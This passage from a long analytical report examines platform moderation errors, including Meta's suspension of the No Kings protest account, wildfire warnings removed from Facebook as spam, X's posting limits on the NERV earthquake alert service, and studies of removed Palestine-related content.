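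Stone wrote that the rate of reading "sharply increased (~4x volume) in intense bursts". News reports took this to mean four times a normal rate or normal human browsing. It could also mean that the tool read four times as much on 17 October as it had on earlier days. If so, Meta's systems had allowed the tool to run until the protest made it busier. A fourfold rise is unremarkable for a group trying to follow thousands of events at once.

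Business Standard noted that Stone did not identify the tool, who was running it or what it was doing with the account. If a coalition volunteer had connected Claude to the account to track the hashtag, Meta's software would have correctly detected an automated reader but wrongly classified it as hostile. A temporary limit on reading would then have dealt with the traffic while leaving the page online. If a stranger had used the tool to read the coalition's page, Meta would have suspended the account being read, and anyone could get a rival suspended by reading its posts quickly. Bloomberg's paraphrase of Meta's findings refers to the account's own "reading" activity, which points to the first possibility.

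In its letter, sent the day after the second explanation, the coalition asks which actions broke which policies, whether Meta will release its enforcement logs, and how far AI agents are involved in building or running the automated systems that Meta blamed. The letter does not mention Claude. No Kings did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions about the tool, and the Bloomberg report contains no comment from Anthropic. In that coverage, Meta is the only source for the claim that Claude was involved.

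Neither explanation accounts for the trouble organisers reported with the hashtag. In a Threads post quoted by Wallace, the coalition said people had told it they could not open some posts about #NoKings and early voting on Meta's platforms, or that Meta seemed to be limiting them. In its letter, the coalition asked why the tag stopped loading on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon. A reading tool attached to one account would not obviously affect a hashtag that anyone can use. A surge filter like the one in 2020 might have caused the trouble, but so might heavy traffic or a display fault like TikTok's, and user reports alone are not enough to tell which.

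Public officials then put similar questions to Meta. Five Democratic senators wrote on 22 October, asking, among other things, whether a person or an automated process had decided to remove the account, according to IANS's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout* (2026). On 26 October, 14 state attorneys general sent their own letter. Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Urges Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity* quotes the Connecticut attorney general, William Tong, who led the group: "This is not Meta's first election cycle." Tong argued that a company with Meta's experience should be able to handle a surge from a widely publicised event. The criticism is fair because No Kings had announced its date in advance, whereas a sudden disaster gives a platform no warning that ordinary behaviour is about to change.

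The attorneys general also asked Meta to disclose any other legitimate election-related accounts that it had suspended or made unavailable during the election cycle. An answer would be more useful than further explanation of the No Kings case because it would show whether the mistake was isolated. Both letters set a deadline of 29 October. *AG Rayfield Calls on Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release on the attorneys general's letter, quotes Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, as saying that Meta owed the public a clear explanation of "what went wrong" and of how it would prevent a repeat.

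### Admissions with less detail

Ten days after the No Kings suspension, Meta took down another political account during an event. Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, was holding a rally in Osceola County on 27 October, a week before the election. Her campaign was posting from it on Latinos Con Angie, an Instagram page for Latino voters, when the page disappeared. Carbonaro (2026) reported in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the page was back by early the next morning. According to Wallace, Meta blamed its automation for this suspension too.

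The notice to the campaign cited Meta's standards on "account integrity" and referred to the account "or activity on it", wording that could cover almost anything. Posting in quick succession from a rally might trip a rate limit, but the notice does not confirm that this was the trigger. Nixon had 180 days to appeal, until 25 April 2027, but the vote was seven days away.

In September 2026 Instagram suspended the accounts of Albanian groups protesting against a luxury resort that Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, plans to develop in the country. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Legum said that the company had "disabled" the accounts "by mistake". That admission is vague, since the mistake could have come from a spam filter, a reviewer or a response to a wave of hostile reports. The case is evidence that Meta wrongly suspended protesters, but not that an anti-spam system did it.

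Facebook stopped readers from sharing an article by the journalist Gil Duran that criticised technology executives, and Meta then gave two conflicting explanations. Its support team told Duran that the company may restrict content it considers "sensitive or controversial", and mentioned the article's criticism of industry figures. A Meta spokesperson later called that reply factually inaccurate and said that automated systems had mistaken the article for spam, the Latin Times reported. The support team may have guessed. A user in Duran's position has no means of checking either official explanation, one of which describes political censorship.

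### Error or political favour

Legum gives several reasons to suspect Meta's motives. The No Kings suspension followed other errors that affected Trump's critics, including the Albanian suspensions and restrictions on the accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Meta gave $1 million to Trump's second inauguration and $5 million towards a White House ballroom, and it paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from Facebook. It also appointed Dana White, a Trump ally, to its board and Dina Powell McCormick, an official in Trump's first administration, as its president. Legum asked Meta whether the administration or allied groups had contacted it about No Kings. Meta did not answer and pointed to Stone's second statement.

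Some campaigners went further. Common Cause, which campaigns on voting and democracy, called the suspension "an alarming act of corporate censorship". In its petition *Tell Meta*, the media-policy group Free Press describes the suspension as part of a pattern of giving in to the administration and tells the company that "you can't hide behind AI".

Nobody has produced evidence that Meta acted on a political instruction. IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* (2026) reported that the company "has not been shown" to have targeted the group for its views, and that the senators' inquiry did not establish any direction from the administration. Meta's ties to Trump give it a possible motive, but that does not show that anyone at Meta made this decision. Meta's failure to answer a reporter's question is weak evidence either way.

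The suspension's timing is consistent with both deliberate suppression and an automated error, although it is what makes the suspension look most suspicious. Someone who wanted to silence No Kings would choose the height of its biggest day, which is also when a system that reacts to sudden activity is most likely to make a mistake. The quick reversal counts somewhat against a plan to suppress the group, but does not rule one out, because losing an account for an afternoon can deprive organisers of most of what they wanted from the day, even if the company apologises promptly.

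A list of errors against one political side is weak evidence of bias. By its own figures, Meta makes so many mistaken removals that a critic could probably compile such a list for any side. In Brazil, the campaign of Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, also said that Meta had treated it unfairly. To show bias, an investigator would need to compare how often Meta wrongly suspends similar accounts on opposing sides, adjusting for how active they are. Outsiders do not have the data for this, and Meta has not published it.

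Political favour could also affect these cases without anyone deciding to suspend a particular account. A company chooses which accounts get extra protection from its own software, and it could protect some political figures better than others. Genuine errors can therefore fall more heavily on people the company has less reason to please. In its letter, the coalition asked how Meta's protections for high-profile accounts apply to Trump and his allies and to civil society groups. The Oversight Board's co-chairs said Meta's safeguards should have caught the No Kings error. Of the accusations against Meta, unequal protection seems the most plausible, but it too is unproven.

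### A deliberate removal in Chicago

A year before the No Kings suspension, Meta deliberately removed ICE Sighting-Chicagoland, a Facebook group whose tens of thousands of members shared sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. In October 2025 Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, said that the Justice Department had contacted Meta about the group and that Facebook had removed it. She said people were using it to target agents. Meta said the group had broken its policy against coordinated harm. At the time, residents and protesters were clashing with federal agents in Chicago (*Meta bends to federal pressure, deletes ICE surveillance watchdog page*, Associated Press, 2025).

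People disagree about whether Meta was right. If members used the group to threaten officers or help someone attack them, a platform would have grounds to act no matter who complained. If they were mainly telling neighbours where officers were working in public, Meta removed a large amount of ordinary political and practical speech at a government's request. Either way, the removal differs from a spam filter's false positive because an official asked for it and Meta defended it under a named rule instead of apologising.

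Free Press sees the Chicago and No Kings cases as part of the same pattern. The Chicago case shows that Meta will sometimes remove an activist group after the administration asks it to, so the coalition's questions about government contact are reasonable, but it does not show that the administration asked for the No Kings suspension. The public facts of the two cases also differ considerably. The attorney general publicly took credit for the Chicago removal in October 2025, while Meta restored the No Kings account the same afternoon in October 2026 and apologized.

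But outsiders know about the request in Chicago mainly because Bondi chose to announce it. If the Justice Department had kept quiet, the group's members would have known only that Meta accused it of breaking a rule. So the lack of a similar announcement about No Kings is only modest evidence that no official made a request.

### What a company's admission can prove

When Meta or Twitter says that it wrongly suspended an account, there is little reason to doubt that the suspension took place or that the company now considers it a mistake, because companies do not usually invent errors that embarrass them. The admission also rules out the common defence that the user had broken the rules.

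The stated cause deserves less confidence than the admission of error. Admitting an error hurts a company more than saying nothing, but blaming software is convenient when critics accuse it of censorship. A dishonest company would also say that a spam filter had misfired. Even an honest spokesperson may be wrong in the first few hours, before engineers have traced the fault. An honest mistake is the most charitable reading of Stone's two statements, and a likely one, because a company inventing a cover story would have little reason to replace it a day later with a more complicated one. If that reading is right, anyone who relied on the Saturday statement was misinformed about the cause. The 2020 explanation came while Instagram was still fixing the fault, so it deserves some of the same caution.

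Published admissions also can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen, because they cover the mistakes that were easiest to notice and most embarrassing to leave alone. The No Kings account was prominent and its outage was public. Duran is a journalist who first got an answer from Meta's support team after repeated inquiries. Users in 2020 could see an error message and post screenshots of it. A local group of 300 people whose posts quietly lose reach has no error message to share and probably no reporter to contact.

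Meta's internal records could settle much of the argument over the No Kings suspension. A full enforcement log would probably show which system acted, which rule it applied, what activity it measured and whether an employee intervened before or after the suspension. An investigator would also need records of Meta's contact with officials, since the log might not include an employee's reasons for intervening. Meta could show both to an independent investigator without publishing details that would help scrapers evade detection.

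Without Meta's cooperation, outsiders have to look for evidence elsewhere. On 19 October, CREW (2026), a Washington watchdog group, requested government records that might show whether the Trump administration was involved in the suspension. A federal records request can uncover an email from an official to Meta, but not Meta's own logs. Even if the search finds nothing, an official may have contacted Meta in an unrecorded phone call.

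## Emergency information removed as spam during disasters

In the summer of 2024, Facebook removed dozens of posts about wildfires in the western United States and accused the people who wrote them of spamming. Nobody at Meta has an obvious reason to hide an evacuation order from people fleeing a fire, so disasters are a useful comparison for the protest cases, where Meta's motives are in dispute.

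### The 2024 wildfire season

On the afternoon of 8 September 2024, a fire started near an apartment complex in Clearlake, a remote town in Northern California, and quickly spread to homes and cars. Lauri Hutchinson, a retired firefighter who works as a fire safety coordinator, was across the lake, where her husband's fire radio was carrying calls for evacuations. She posted what she knew on the Facebook page of the Lake County Fire Safe Council and kept adding updates on evacuations and the fire's direction. Then a retired sheriff's deputy asked why she had deleted the post. She had not deleted it, but the post and its updates had disappeared, according to the Washington Post investigation *Facebook Is Blocking Emergency Warnings As Wildfires Roar Through West* (Sacks, 2024).

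The Post collected more than 40 examples of Facebook removing emergency posts during at least 20 wildfires since June. Its reporters were in touch with nearly 20 residents, Facebook users, moderators and disaster workers who had lost posts this way, according to The Cool Down's *Facebook lands in hot water after marking vital wildfire safety warnings* (2024). Mashable's *Facebook flagged and removed emergency wildfire information as 'spam'* (2024) reports that many of the posts included links to or screenshots from Watch Duty, a nonprofit app that sends live wildfire alerts. Facebook also marked posts from public agencies as spam, including the US Forest Service and California's state fire agency, Cal Fire, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 796*.

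Facebook's standard explanation was that "you tried to get likes, follows, shares or video views in a misleading way". Facebook was accusing the author of deception without identifying anything misleading in the post, so a volunteer who had just shared an official evacuation map couldn't tell whether to drop the link, post less often or reword the text.

Many users may not have seen even that explanation in time. BOOM's *Facebook Flags And Deletes Crucial Fire Safety Info Amid West Coast Wildfires* reports that none of them were notified that their posts had been removed, so they presumably found the explanation only when they went looking. Hutchinson learned of the removal from a reader. When a warning is silently removed during a fire, the person who posted it believes that the neighbours have it, and the neighbours may take the lack of new posts to mean that nothing has changed.

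The AI Incident Database describes the removals as potentially endangering lives. This is a fair description of the risk, but it does not show that a missing post led to an injury. Residents may also have received warnings by text, by radio or from a deputy at the door. The Post's collection cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many emergency posts Facebook left up or how many it removed without a reporter hearing about it.

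Facebook acknowledged the problem only after the Post's inquiry, although users had complained earlier, according to the same database. Meta told the newspaper that it was "investigating this issue", TipRanks reported, but it does not appear to have published a cause or announced a fix. No one seems to have published a comparable count for the 2025 and 2026 fire seasons. Meta may have corrected the fault, or reporters may have stopped collecting examples.

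### The Lone Rock Fire page

A government notice from Oregon gives a clearer idea of what Facebook's systems were reacting to. The Lone Rock Fire began on 13 July 2024. A week later it covered almost 84,000 acres and 800 people were working on it. KTVZ (2024) reported that the local sheriff's office had just issued a "GO NOW" evacuation order for the town of Spray. On the morning of 20 July, the fire's managers invited residents to a 6 pm meeting in a school gym and said people could also follow it on the fire's Facebook page.

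InciWeb is the US government's public information site for wildfires. Its notice *Facebook Page Temporarily Not Functional due to Facebook Review 07-20-2024* (2024) announced a "sudden, unannounced and temporary hold" on a Facebook page for wildfire information. It said Facebook administrators had flagged the page's "newness and engagement level". Facebook had also removed that day's operations video as spam. Before noon, fire managers had to move a planned livestream to the incident team's own Facebook page, and they posted a YouTube link to the video. Forecasters had issued a warning of hot, dry and unstable weather from 11 that morning until late on Sunday.

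A page for a wildfire is almost inevitably new, because nobody can create it before the fire starts, and if it is useful, much of the surrounding county will visit it within days. A fraudulent donation page might look much the same, but a quick check of InciWeb would have distinguished them.

The notice is second-hand evidence, since the fire team was relaying what Facebook had told it, and the message it attributed to "administrators" may have been automated. But the team wrote the notice the same day, almost two months before the Post's investigation, and had no dispute with Meta. The team also said the same thing had happened to other fire pages. By 27 July, when the fire had grown to 136,713 acres, managers were again directing people to the Facebook page for a community meeting, according to Elkhorn Media Group's *Lone Rock Fire update for July 27* (2024), so the hold had apparently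 ended within a week.

One of those other pages may have been for the Interlaken Fire in Colorado, which began on 11 June 2024. An InciWeb (2024) update two days later already listed a Facebook page for the fire, while some nearby areas were under pre-evacuation notices. On 20 June the fire team announced that Facebook had suspended the page for 3,649 days, about ten years. The team was disputing the decision "again", according to InciWeb's *Interlake Fire Facebook Suspended 06-20-2024* (2024), and sent readers to the local national forest's page.

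The timing limited the damage, because firefighters had the blaze 95% contained by the next morning and planned only one more daily update. That morning's bulletin, InciWeb's *Interlaken Fire Update 06-21-2024* (2024), still recommended the Facebook page, either because Facebook had restored it or because nobody had edited the standard text. The notice gives no reason for the suspension, so the page's age is only a plausible trigger.

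### The same notice on ordinary news

The Lone Rock hold fits the idea that a burst of attention can make a real page look abusive. The 40 removals the Post collected are weaker evidence for this idea than they seem, because in the same months Facebook was also removing news posts unrelated to any such burst.

In May and June 2024, Facebook removed posts linking to routine articles from small publishers in Britain, the United States and several other countries, according to *Publishers around the world hit by Facebook labelling news as spam* (Tobitt, 2024, Press Gazette). One publisher lost about ten posts in a month, including one about a walking football group. The Birkenhead News lost more than 20 in under three weeks. Facebook accused the publishers of seeking likes and shares "in a misleading way", the same wording the wildfire volunteers saw. A Czech sports site found that Facebook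 removed many of its posts linking to articles but left its photo and video posts up, which suggests a faulty link filter.

Such a filter could also have removed wildfire posts on an ordinary day. According to BOOM's summary of the Post's findings, most of the removed posts contained external links, some to official government sites. But a bad link filter would not obviously explain why posts with Watch Duty screenshots disappeared, and the notice may be stock text that Facebook attaches to many kinds of spam decisions. The Lone Rock operations video could fit either explanation. If the team posted it as a YouTube link, the link may have been the problem.

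Facebook had made a similar mistake in March 2020, when schools were closing because of the coronavirus and users found that they could not post links to news about the closures. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, blamed a bug in an anti-spam system and said later the same day that the company had restored all the posts, according to Associated Press' *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (2020). Rosen said the system was meant to remove links to abusive websites and had also removed posts on many other topics, NDTV reported. Because people were posting about the virus that week, the bug looked like suppression of news about it. In notices to some of the publishers in 2024, Meta said it was short of reviewers because of Covid-19, which led Press Gazette to ask whether an old bug had returned.

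Hostile users may also get posts removed by reporting them as spam. In July 2024 Facebook took down scores of posts by In-Depth Solomons, a newsroom in Solomon Islands, for several hours. Meta blamed a "technical error", but an expert quoted by OCCRP (2024), a network of investigative journalists to which the newsroom belongs, thought it more likely that users had reported the posts as spam. Most of the blocked posts came from this newsroom, which fits a reporting campaign, but a few came from news organisations in Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa, which such a campaign would have had less reason to target.

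### Posting limits on X after the Noto earthquake

On 1 January 2024, a powerful earthquake struck Japan's Noto Peninsula, in Ishikawa prefecture. During the disaster, X stopped automated posts from NERV, an alert service with more than two million followers on its Japanese account. The IT company Gehirn runs NERV, which relays data from the Japan Meteorological Agency. Vice (2024) reported that NERV wrote that X appeared to have limited its accounts because of "the frequent posting of information updates" and urged followers to install its own app. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk’s X blocked natural disaster warning, information account* also says the account was temporarily unable to post.

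False information continued to spread on X. Vice found that a paying verified user had posted a video of a 2021 landslide as if it showed the new earthquake, and the post had roughly 750,000 views. Another verified user presented footage from 2011 as breaking news and drew more than 600,000 views. The limit applied to the number of automated posts, regardless of their accuracy. X responded to Vice's request for comment with an automatic reply saying it was busy.

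Kawamoto, the owner of a smaller earthquake bot that became popular after Japan's 2011 disaster, had predicted this kind of failure eleven months earlier. In February 2023 Twitter (now X) decided to charge for its API, the interface through which programs post, but to leave it free for accounts that sent fewer than 1,500 posts a month. Kawamoto told Fortune (2023) that the cap would be a problem after a large earthquake with many aftershocks. The cap allows an average of 50 posts a day, and a bot posting once a minute would reach it in 25 hours. Kawamoto wanted to be able to pay for extra posts as needed. NERV did not specify which cap it had reached, and a service of its size may have been on a different plan.

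X's limit did not depend on software judging NERV abusive, so it is not a false positive in the sense that the Facebook removals are. The limit worked as written, and it had a commercial purpose as well as making automated spam more expensive. It failed in an emergency because its designers had set it for ordinary months. Correcting this should be easier than retraining a classifier, since X could exempt a few known alert services by name.

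### Comparing the disaster and protest cases

The disaster cases involve four familiar signals of abuse, but the evidence that each one caused the mistake varies in quality.

| Signal | Disaster case | Evidence that it was the trigger | Closest protest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New page | Lone Rock, perhaps Interlaken | For Lone Rock, the fire team's report of what Facebook flagged. For Interlaken, only the page's age | None confirmed |
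| Sudden engagement | Lone Rock | The fire team's report | #blacklivesmatter in 2020, by Instagram's own account |
| Repeated link | Wildfire posts linking to Watch Duty and public agencies | Most of the removed posts had links, but Meta named no trigger | None confirmed |
| Rapid updates | NERV, perhaps Hutchinson's thread | For NERV, its own statements. For Hutchinson, only the timing | No Kings, in the explanation that Meta later replaced |

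These cases make it easier to believe that the errors affecting protest content were unintentional. Facebook put a hold on the Lone Rock page the day after an evacuation order and hours before a public meeting, but nobody suggests that it wanted to silence Oregon's firefighters. So the equally damaging timing of the No Kings suspension is poor evidence that it was deliberate.

The local news removals show how such errors can look politically motivated to the person affected. Within 24 hours, Paul Winspear, who edits the Bishop's Stortford Independent, lost three posts about two election stories, both of which showed the local Conservative candidate "in a poor light". An editor who knew only about those removals could reasonably suspect political interference, but Facebook was also deleting posts about walking football, which makes interference less likely. Protest organisers usually see only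 their own removals, and Meta rarely tells them what else its software removed that week.

This evidence does not show that any particular protest suspension was accidental, because a company whose spam filters often fail can also plausibly blame them for a deliberate removal. The wildfire cases also fit poorly with Meta's final explanation for the No Kings suspension, which was rapid automated reading, because no fire page is known to have been taken down for that reason.

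The comparison with blocked evacuation notices can't rule out unequal treatment either, because software can wrongly block fire pages and still make more mistakes about one political side than another. Wallace reported that Brazil's electoral prosecutors made a similar argument in October 2026, after Meta blamed technical errors for restrictions on President Lula's campaign. The prosecutors told the court that the errors differed between the two candidates, which in their view undermined Meta's explanation.

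Some mistaken removals during disasters are unrelated to how much or how quickly people post. After floods devastated the Libyan city of Derna in September 2023, Meta used its rules on dangerous organisations to remove a video supporting the victims, and restored it only when the Oversight Board raised the user's appeal. A higher rate limit or a surge filter that was slower to trigger would not have prevented that removal, and neither would protect a protester whose slogan a content classifier mislabels.

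Protest groups would also be harder to protect in advance than emergency services. A platform can check a fire agency's new page against a government website, and the agency will confirm that the page is genuine. Protest groups have no equivalent official listing, and some of their members hide their names for good reason. Asking the government to confirm which groups are genuine would give officials influence over which of their critics are protected.

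## What user reports, test accounts and an outside audit show

Company admissions and news reports mostly cover one mistake at a time, so they can't show whether a platform makes more mistakes about some groups than others. An advocacy organisation, journalists and a consultancy hired by Meta have tried to find out, mainly by studying Palestinian and Israel-Gaza content on Facebook and Instagram. The advocacy organisation collected complaints from users, the journalists ran test accounts, and the consultancy examined Meta's internal records. None of them measured how common the errors are. Their findings show more about whom the errors affect, although each project looked at a different group of people.

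### Complaints from users

Human Rights Watch's *Meta’s Broken Promises* (2023) documents 1,050 cases of Facebook and Instagram removing or suppressing content about Israel and Palestine in October and November 2023, after the Hamas-led attack on Israel and during Israel's bombardment of Gaza. The content came from more than 60 countries. The organisation had publicly asked for evidence of online censorship of any viewpoint. It requested screenshots of the original post and any notice from the platform, and asked people who thought their audience had shrunk for earlier engagement figures.

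By 28 November the researchers had received 1,285 emails. They discarded reports that lacked evidence or were about another subject, screened the rest for incitement, and left out any post whose context they couldn't establish. They used the users' own material and public information, and had no access to Meta's enforcement records.

Six patterns each appeared in at least 100 cases. Meta removed posts, stories and comments, and suspended or permanently disabled accounts. It blocked people from liking, commenting or sharing for between 24 hours and three months. It also stopped them from following or tagging other accounts, and withdrew features such as live video. Users also reported shadow banning, in which fewer people saw their content, without explanation.

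Some of the removals are hard to defend. Several users posted the same photograph of a dead father in Gaza holding his dead daughter, and it was removed under the rule against nudity and sexual activity, although both were clothed. The repetition suggests a bad entry in a matching bank, but a classifier could also make the same mistake each time. Instagram also removed a repost of a Turkish broadcaster's report that Israeli forces had ordered a children's hospital to evacuate. Human Rights Watch presumes the repost was removed because the information came from Gaza's health ministry, which is part of the Hamas-led government.

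The evidence of shadow banning is weaker. Several hundred people reported it, and some sent convincing before-and-after screenshots, but many were relying on a hunch. Meta announced on 18 October that it had fixed a bug that reduced the reach of some Instagram Stories, but complaints continued. Someone whose audience has shrunk cannot easily tell whether the cause is a hidden penalty, a bug or followers losing interest.

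### The spam label

When Meta gave a reason, it cited its spam policy more often than any other. In hundreds of cases it removed slogans such as "Free Palestine", "Ceasefire Now" and "From the river to the sea" as spam. Human Rights Watch argues that these statements are clearly not spam, and they aren't in the ordinary sense, since the people posting them weren't selling anything. But thousands of people were posting the same short comments under popular posts, and a filter that looks for repetition would flag them regardless of meaning.

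One user's experience fits this explanation. Instagram at first removed the user's comments as spam a few hours after they appeared, but by the next day it was removing them almost instantly. Then the user could no longer like news posts about Palestine, and eventually could not reply to comments on their own posts. A filter that had learned to recognise a phrase would behave this way, and so would one that was tightening its limits on an account with a growing record. Meta has not said whether either happened.

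Dozens of users said they also could not repost, like or comment on the call for evidence because Instagram had marked it as spam, and Instagram removed comments that gave the email address for complaints. Many accounts were circulating one message with one contact address, as phishing campaigns also do, so a spam filter could well have flagged the posts by mistake. Even so, the restrictions made it harder to use the platform to complain about it, and the project probably missed some cases as a result.

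### Why complaints can't give an error rate

As with the wildfire removals, nobody outside Meta knows how many posts the company handled correctly. The researchers had only complaints from people who saw the call, had kept evidence and chose to write in. Hundreds more reports arrived after the cut-off, bringing the total to 1,736.

Of the 1,050 cases, 1,049 involved support for Palestinians and one involved support for Israel. These counts don't measure how many mistakes Meta made about each side, because Human Rights Watch posted its call for cases in English and Arabic on Instagram, X and TikTok, but in Hebrew only on X. People who follow a human rights organisation are also unlikely to be representative of opinion on the war. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that its cases may not reflect the overall distribution of censorship, though its data show that the call reached people in Israel.

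Only 27 of the cases the project received were in languages other than English, and these were spread across Arabic and five European languages. The sample is therefore good evidence that English speakers around the world had trouble posting in support of Palestinians, but it shows almost nothing about how well Meta moderates Arabic.

The cases are also not necessarily all false positives, because the researchers counted the suppression of speech that human rights law protects. This includes some speech that Meta's rules forbid, such as peaceful praise for a political movement on Meta's list of dangerous organisations.

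Human Rights Watch calls the censorship "systemic and global". Its evidence supports the claim that the same kinds of removal recurred in many countries, often affecting people who had used the platforms for years without a restriction. The evidence does not show that Meta removed a large share of pro-Palestinian content, and the organisation accepts that Meta allows a significant amount of it.

Larger collections also depend on what users choose to report. *The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026) analysed 3,520 cases that users submitted over five years to an observatory run by 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation. Mondoweiss (2026) reported that in almost 70% of them, Meta did not clearly tell users which policy they had broken. That figure could overstate the problem, because users who get a clear explanation have less reason to report a removal. Complaint counts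 are also unreliable for measuring change over time. 7amleh's *Quarterly Report* (2026) recorded 307 cases in May and 114 in June, and warned that the fall might reflect changes in how people report.

### Studies of the Sheikh Jarrah crisis

Similar complaints had followed the crisis of May 2021, when the threatened eviction of Palestinian families from the East Jerusalem neighbourhood of Sheikh Jarrah led to protests and then an eleven-day war. Human Rights Watch (2021) found that Facebook had wrongly removed posts by Palestinians and their supporters, including posts about human rights abuses. Facebook acknowledged some errors.

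In *Opaque algorithms, transparent biases*, Abokhodair, Skop and colleagues (2024) surveyed 201 users about that period and interviewed 12 political influencers. The participants saw Facebook as biased against content supporting Palestinians. Everyone surveyed had already faced moderation, so the survey can describe that experience but not measure how common it was. In a follow-up study, the reasons activists gave for their removals differed widely from the reasons Facebook gave. One side or both must often have been wrong, so a user's belief about why a post disappeared is much weaker evidence than the disappearance itself.

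Some of the same researchers have since studied the later fighting in Gaza. In *Silencing & Surging*, Elmimouni, Rüller and colleagues (2026) describe the improvised technical, emotional and legal help that users gave one another to keep their content visible. They propose dashboards for collective appeals. These could help when a platform makes the same mistake with many people's posts, because a reviewer who sees a single removed slogan cannot know that thousands of others were removed too.

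For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen asked Arab users for posts that Facebook had removed. They collected 448 in Arabic, mostly about the conflict, and had ten other Arab users judge each one. About 60% of the annotators thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules, and 71% personally thought the posts needed no moderation. The gap suggests that some annotators saw a violation but objected to the rule.

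This comes closer to measuring accuracy than a count of complaints, but 60% is not Facebook's error rate in Arabic, because the people who supplied the posts chose which ones to send, and users are more likely to keep and share a removal that angers them. The annotators also interpreted rules they had not been trained to apply. Their judgements still show that many Arabic speakers would not have expected Facebook to remove these posts.

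### Test accounts on Instagram

Test accounts avoid part of this problem because researchers know everything they posted and can see what stays up as well as what disappears. The Markup's investigation *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* used 82 new Instagram accounts and 14 existing ones. Meta limits automated testing, so the journalists operated the accounts by hand.

For the main round of tests described in *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram*, in February 2024, The Markup created 70 accounts in seven groups of ten. It invented two hashtags, #markuptest and #safemarkup, so that outsiders' posts would not interfere, and checked which posts appeared on each hashtag's page. It treated a missing post as a sign of possible shadow banning. Even harmless posts did not always appear, but 148 of 152 everyday photographs showed up on #markuptest at least once in three weeks.

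| What the ten accounts did | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing that could break a rule (the controls) | Every post to #safemarkup appeared at least once, though Instagram hid the hashtag for about eight hours |
| Posted comments that looked like commercial spam | Instagram hid eight of the ten comments from other logged-in users |
| Posted insults | Instagram removed two comments and hid at least five others, some behind an extra click |
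| Used #dm, a hashtag Instagram had banned | 39 of 40 posts appeared on #markuptest at least once |
| Copied comments about the war that Instagram had labelled spam for other users | No separate result published |
| Followed Israeli officials, news sources and campaigners for hostages | All everyday posts appeared at least once |
| Followed Palestinian journalists and ceasefire campaigners | All everyday posts appeared at least once |

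The group that copied real comments was the best chance to test the complaints about spam, but unfortunately its result is missing. If Instagram had removed the same comments from ten quiet new accounts, that would have suggested that the text was the trigger. If the comments had stayed up, the trigger would more likely have been the original users' behaviour or the number of people posting the same thing.

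The clearest finding was that photographs of war appeared less often than other posts. The accounts in the last two groups posted photographs of tanks, soldiers, guns and bombed buildings, with no blood, casualties or people in distress. In the first week, only six of 19 ever appeared on #markuptest, compared with 36 of 38 other posts from the same accounts. By the end, 20 of 29 war photographs (69%) had never appeared, compared with 14 of 172 other posts (8%). The Markup therefore says that war photographs were 8.5 times more likely to be hidden. Instagram did not notify the accounts.

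Nearly all these photographs came from the Israeli army's press unit, so Instagram was not simply hiding one side's images. But a filter that hides pictures of tanks and rubble, whoever posts them, will most affect people who live among them. Dooz, a local news outlet in the West Bank, avoids pictures of tanks, checkpoints and soldiers for fear of a ban, its editor Jalaa Abuarab told The Markup. Dooz also writes "the Greens" instead of "Hamas".

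Instagram may have hidden the posts as a matter of deliberate policy, since it says it will not recommend content that may depict violence. Meta declined to explain why. The comparison is also flawed because the war photographs were already published press images, while the other posts were mostly ordinary pictures of things like pets and plants. Instagram might rank a copied image lower regardless of what it shows.

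### What the test accounts did not find

Posting with #freepalestine or #istandwithisrael made no noticeable difference to whether an account's later photographs appeared. A history of rule-breaking comments made no noticeable difference either, apart from a temporary dip that also affected other accounts. When the testers falsely reported the war photographs for supporting dangerous organisations, the number visible rose from two to four. This suggests that a couple of hostile reports are not enough to hide a post, but an organised campaign might involve hundreds.

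The experiment was far too small to rule out bias. Suppose Instagram wrongly hid 2% of posts from pro-Palestinian accounts and none from pro-Israeli ones. If nine pro-Palestinian accounts posted four photographs each, there would be a 48% chance that all 36 stayed visible. A 2% rate would still be serious for a movement that posts millions of times. The Markup says its results can't be extrapolated to everyone who posts about the war, and it ran no tests of statistical significance because the accounts were not independent.

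The test accounts also had a lot in common with a spam operation. They were new, they shared devices and internet addresses, and they used a hashtag, #markuptest, that nobody else used. Instagram deleted entire captions containing the hashtag dozens of times without telling the accounts. Some users who searched for it saw "100+ posts", but when they selected it, a message said there were no results. Instagram's software may have correctly detected that a few people were running dozens of accounts. The experiment can't show what happens to an established user with years of ordinary activity.

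### No "Request review" button

Instagram offered the test accounts a "Request review" button when it removed comments for bullying, but not when it removed one for spam. The spam finding is based on a single removal in an early trial, but three users who had lost comments about the war told The Markup the same thing. In the February round, Instagram hid most of the spam comments without removing them, so it sent no notice and the accounts had nothing to appeal.

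The users' comments did not resemble the examples of spam in Instagram's notice, such as selling an account or offering a feature that doesn't exist. One was a sarcastic remark on the Israeli state's Instagram page. Meta would not discuss these cases without the users' account names, which the journalists did not share.

Dani Lever, a Meta spokesperson, said that people could appeal spam removals through a "Let us know" link in the notice. In tests, the link sometimes confirmed that Instagram had received the feedback and sometimes did nothing visible. It never opened the review process that the other button opened. In more than 300 of the cases that Human Rights Watch collected, appeal options were also missing or didn't work.

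Spam was the most common label in those cases. If Instagram treats a political slogan as spam, its author may lose both the comment and the normal way of contesting the decision. Robyn Caplan, who researches platform governance at Duke University, pointed out that a broad definition of spam might suit a company that wants fewer appeals. Nobody has shown that Meta acted on that incentive. Lever denied that Meta deliberately labels some content as spam or tries to silence one side. She also acknowledged that more users were reporting content during the war, and that Meta might remove harmless posts by mistake.

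### A review with inside access

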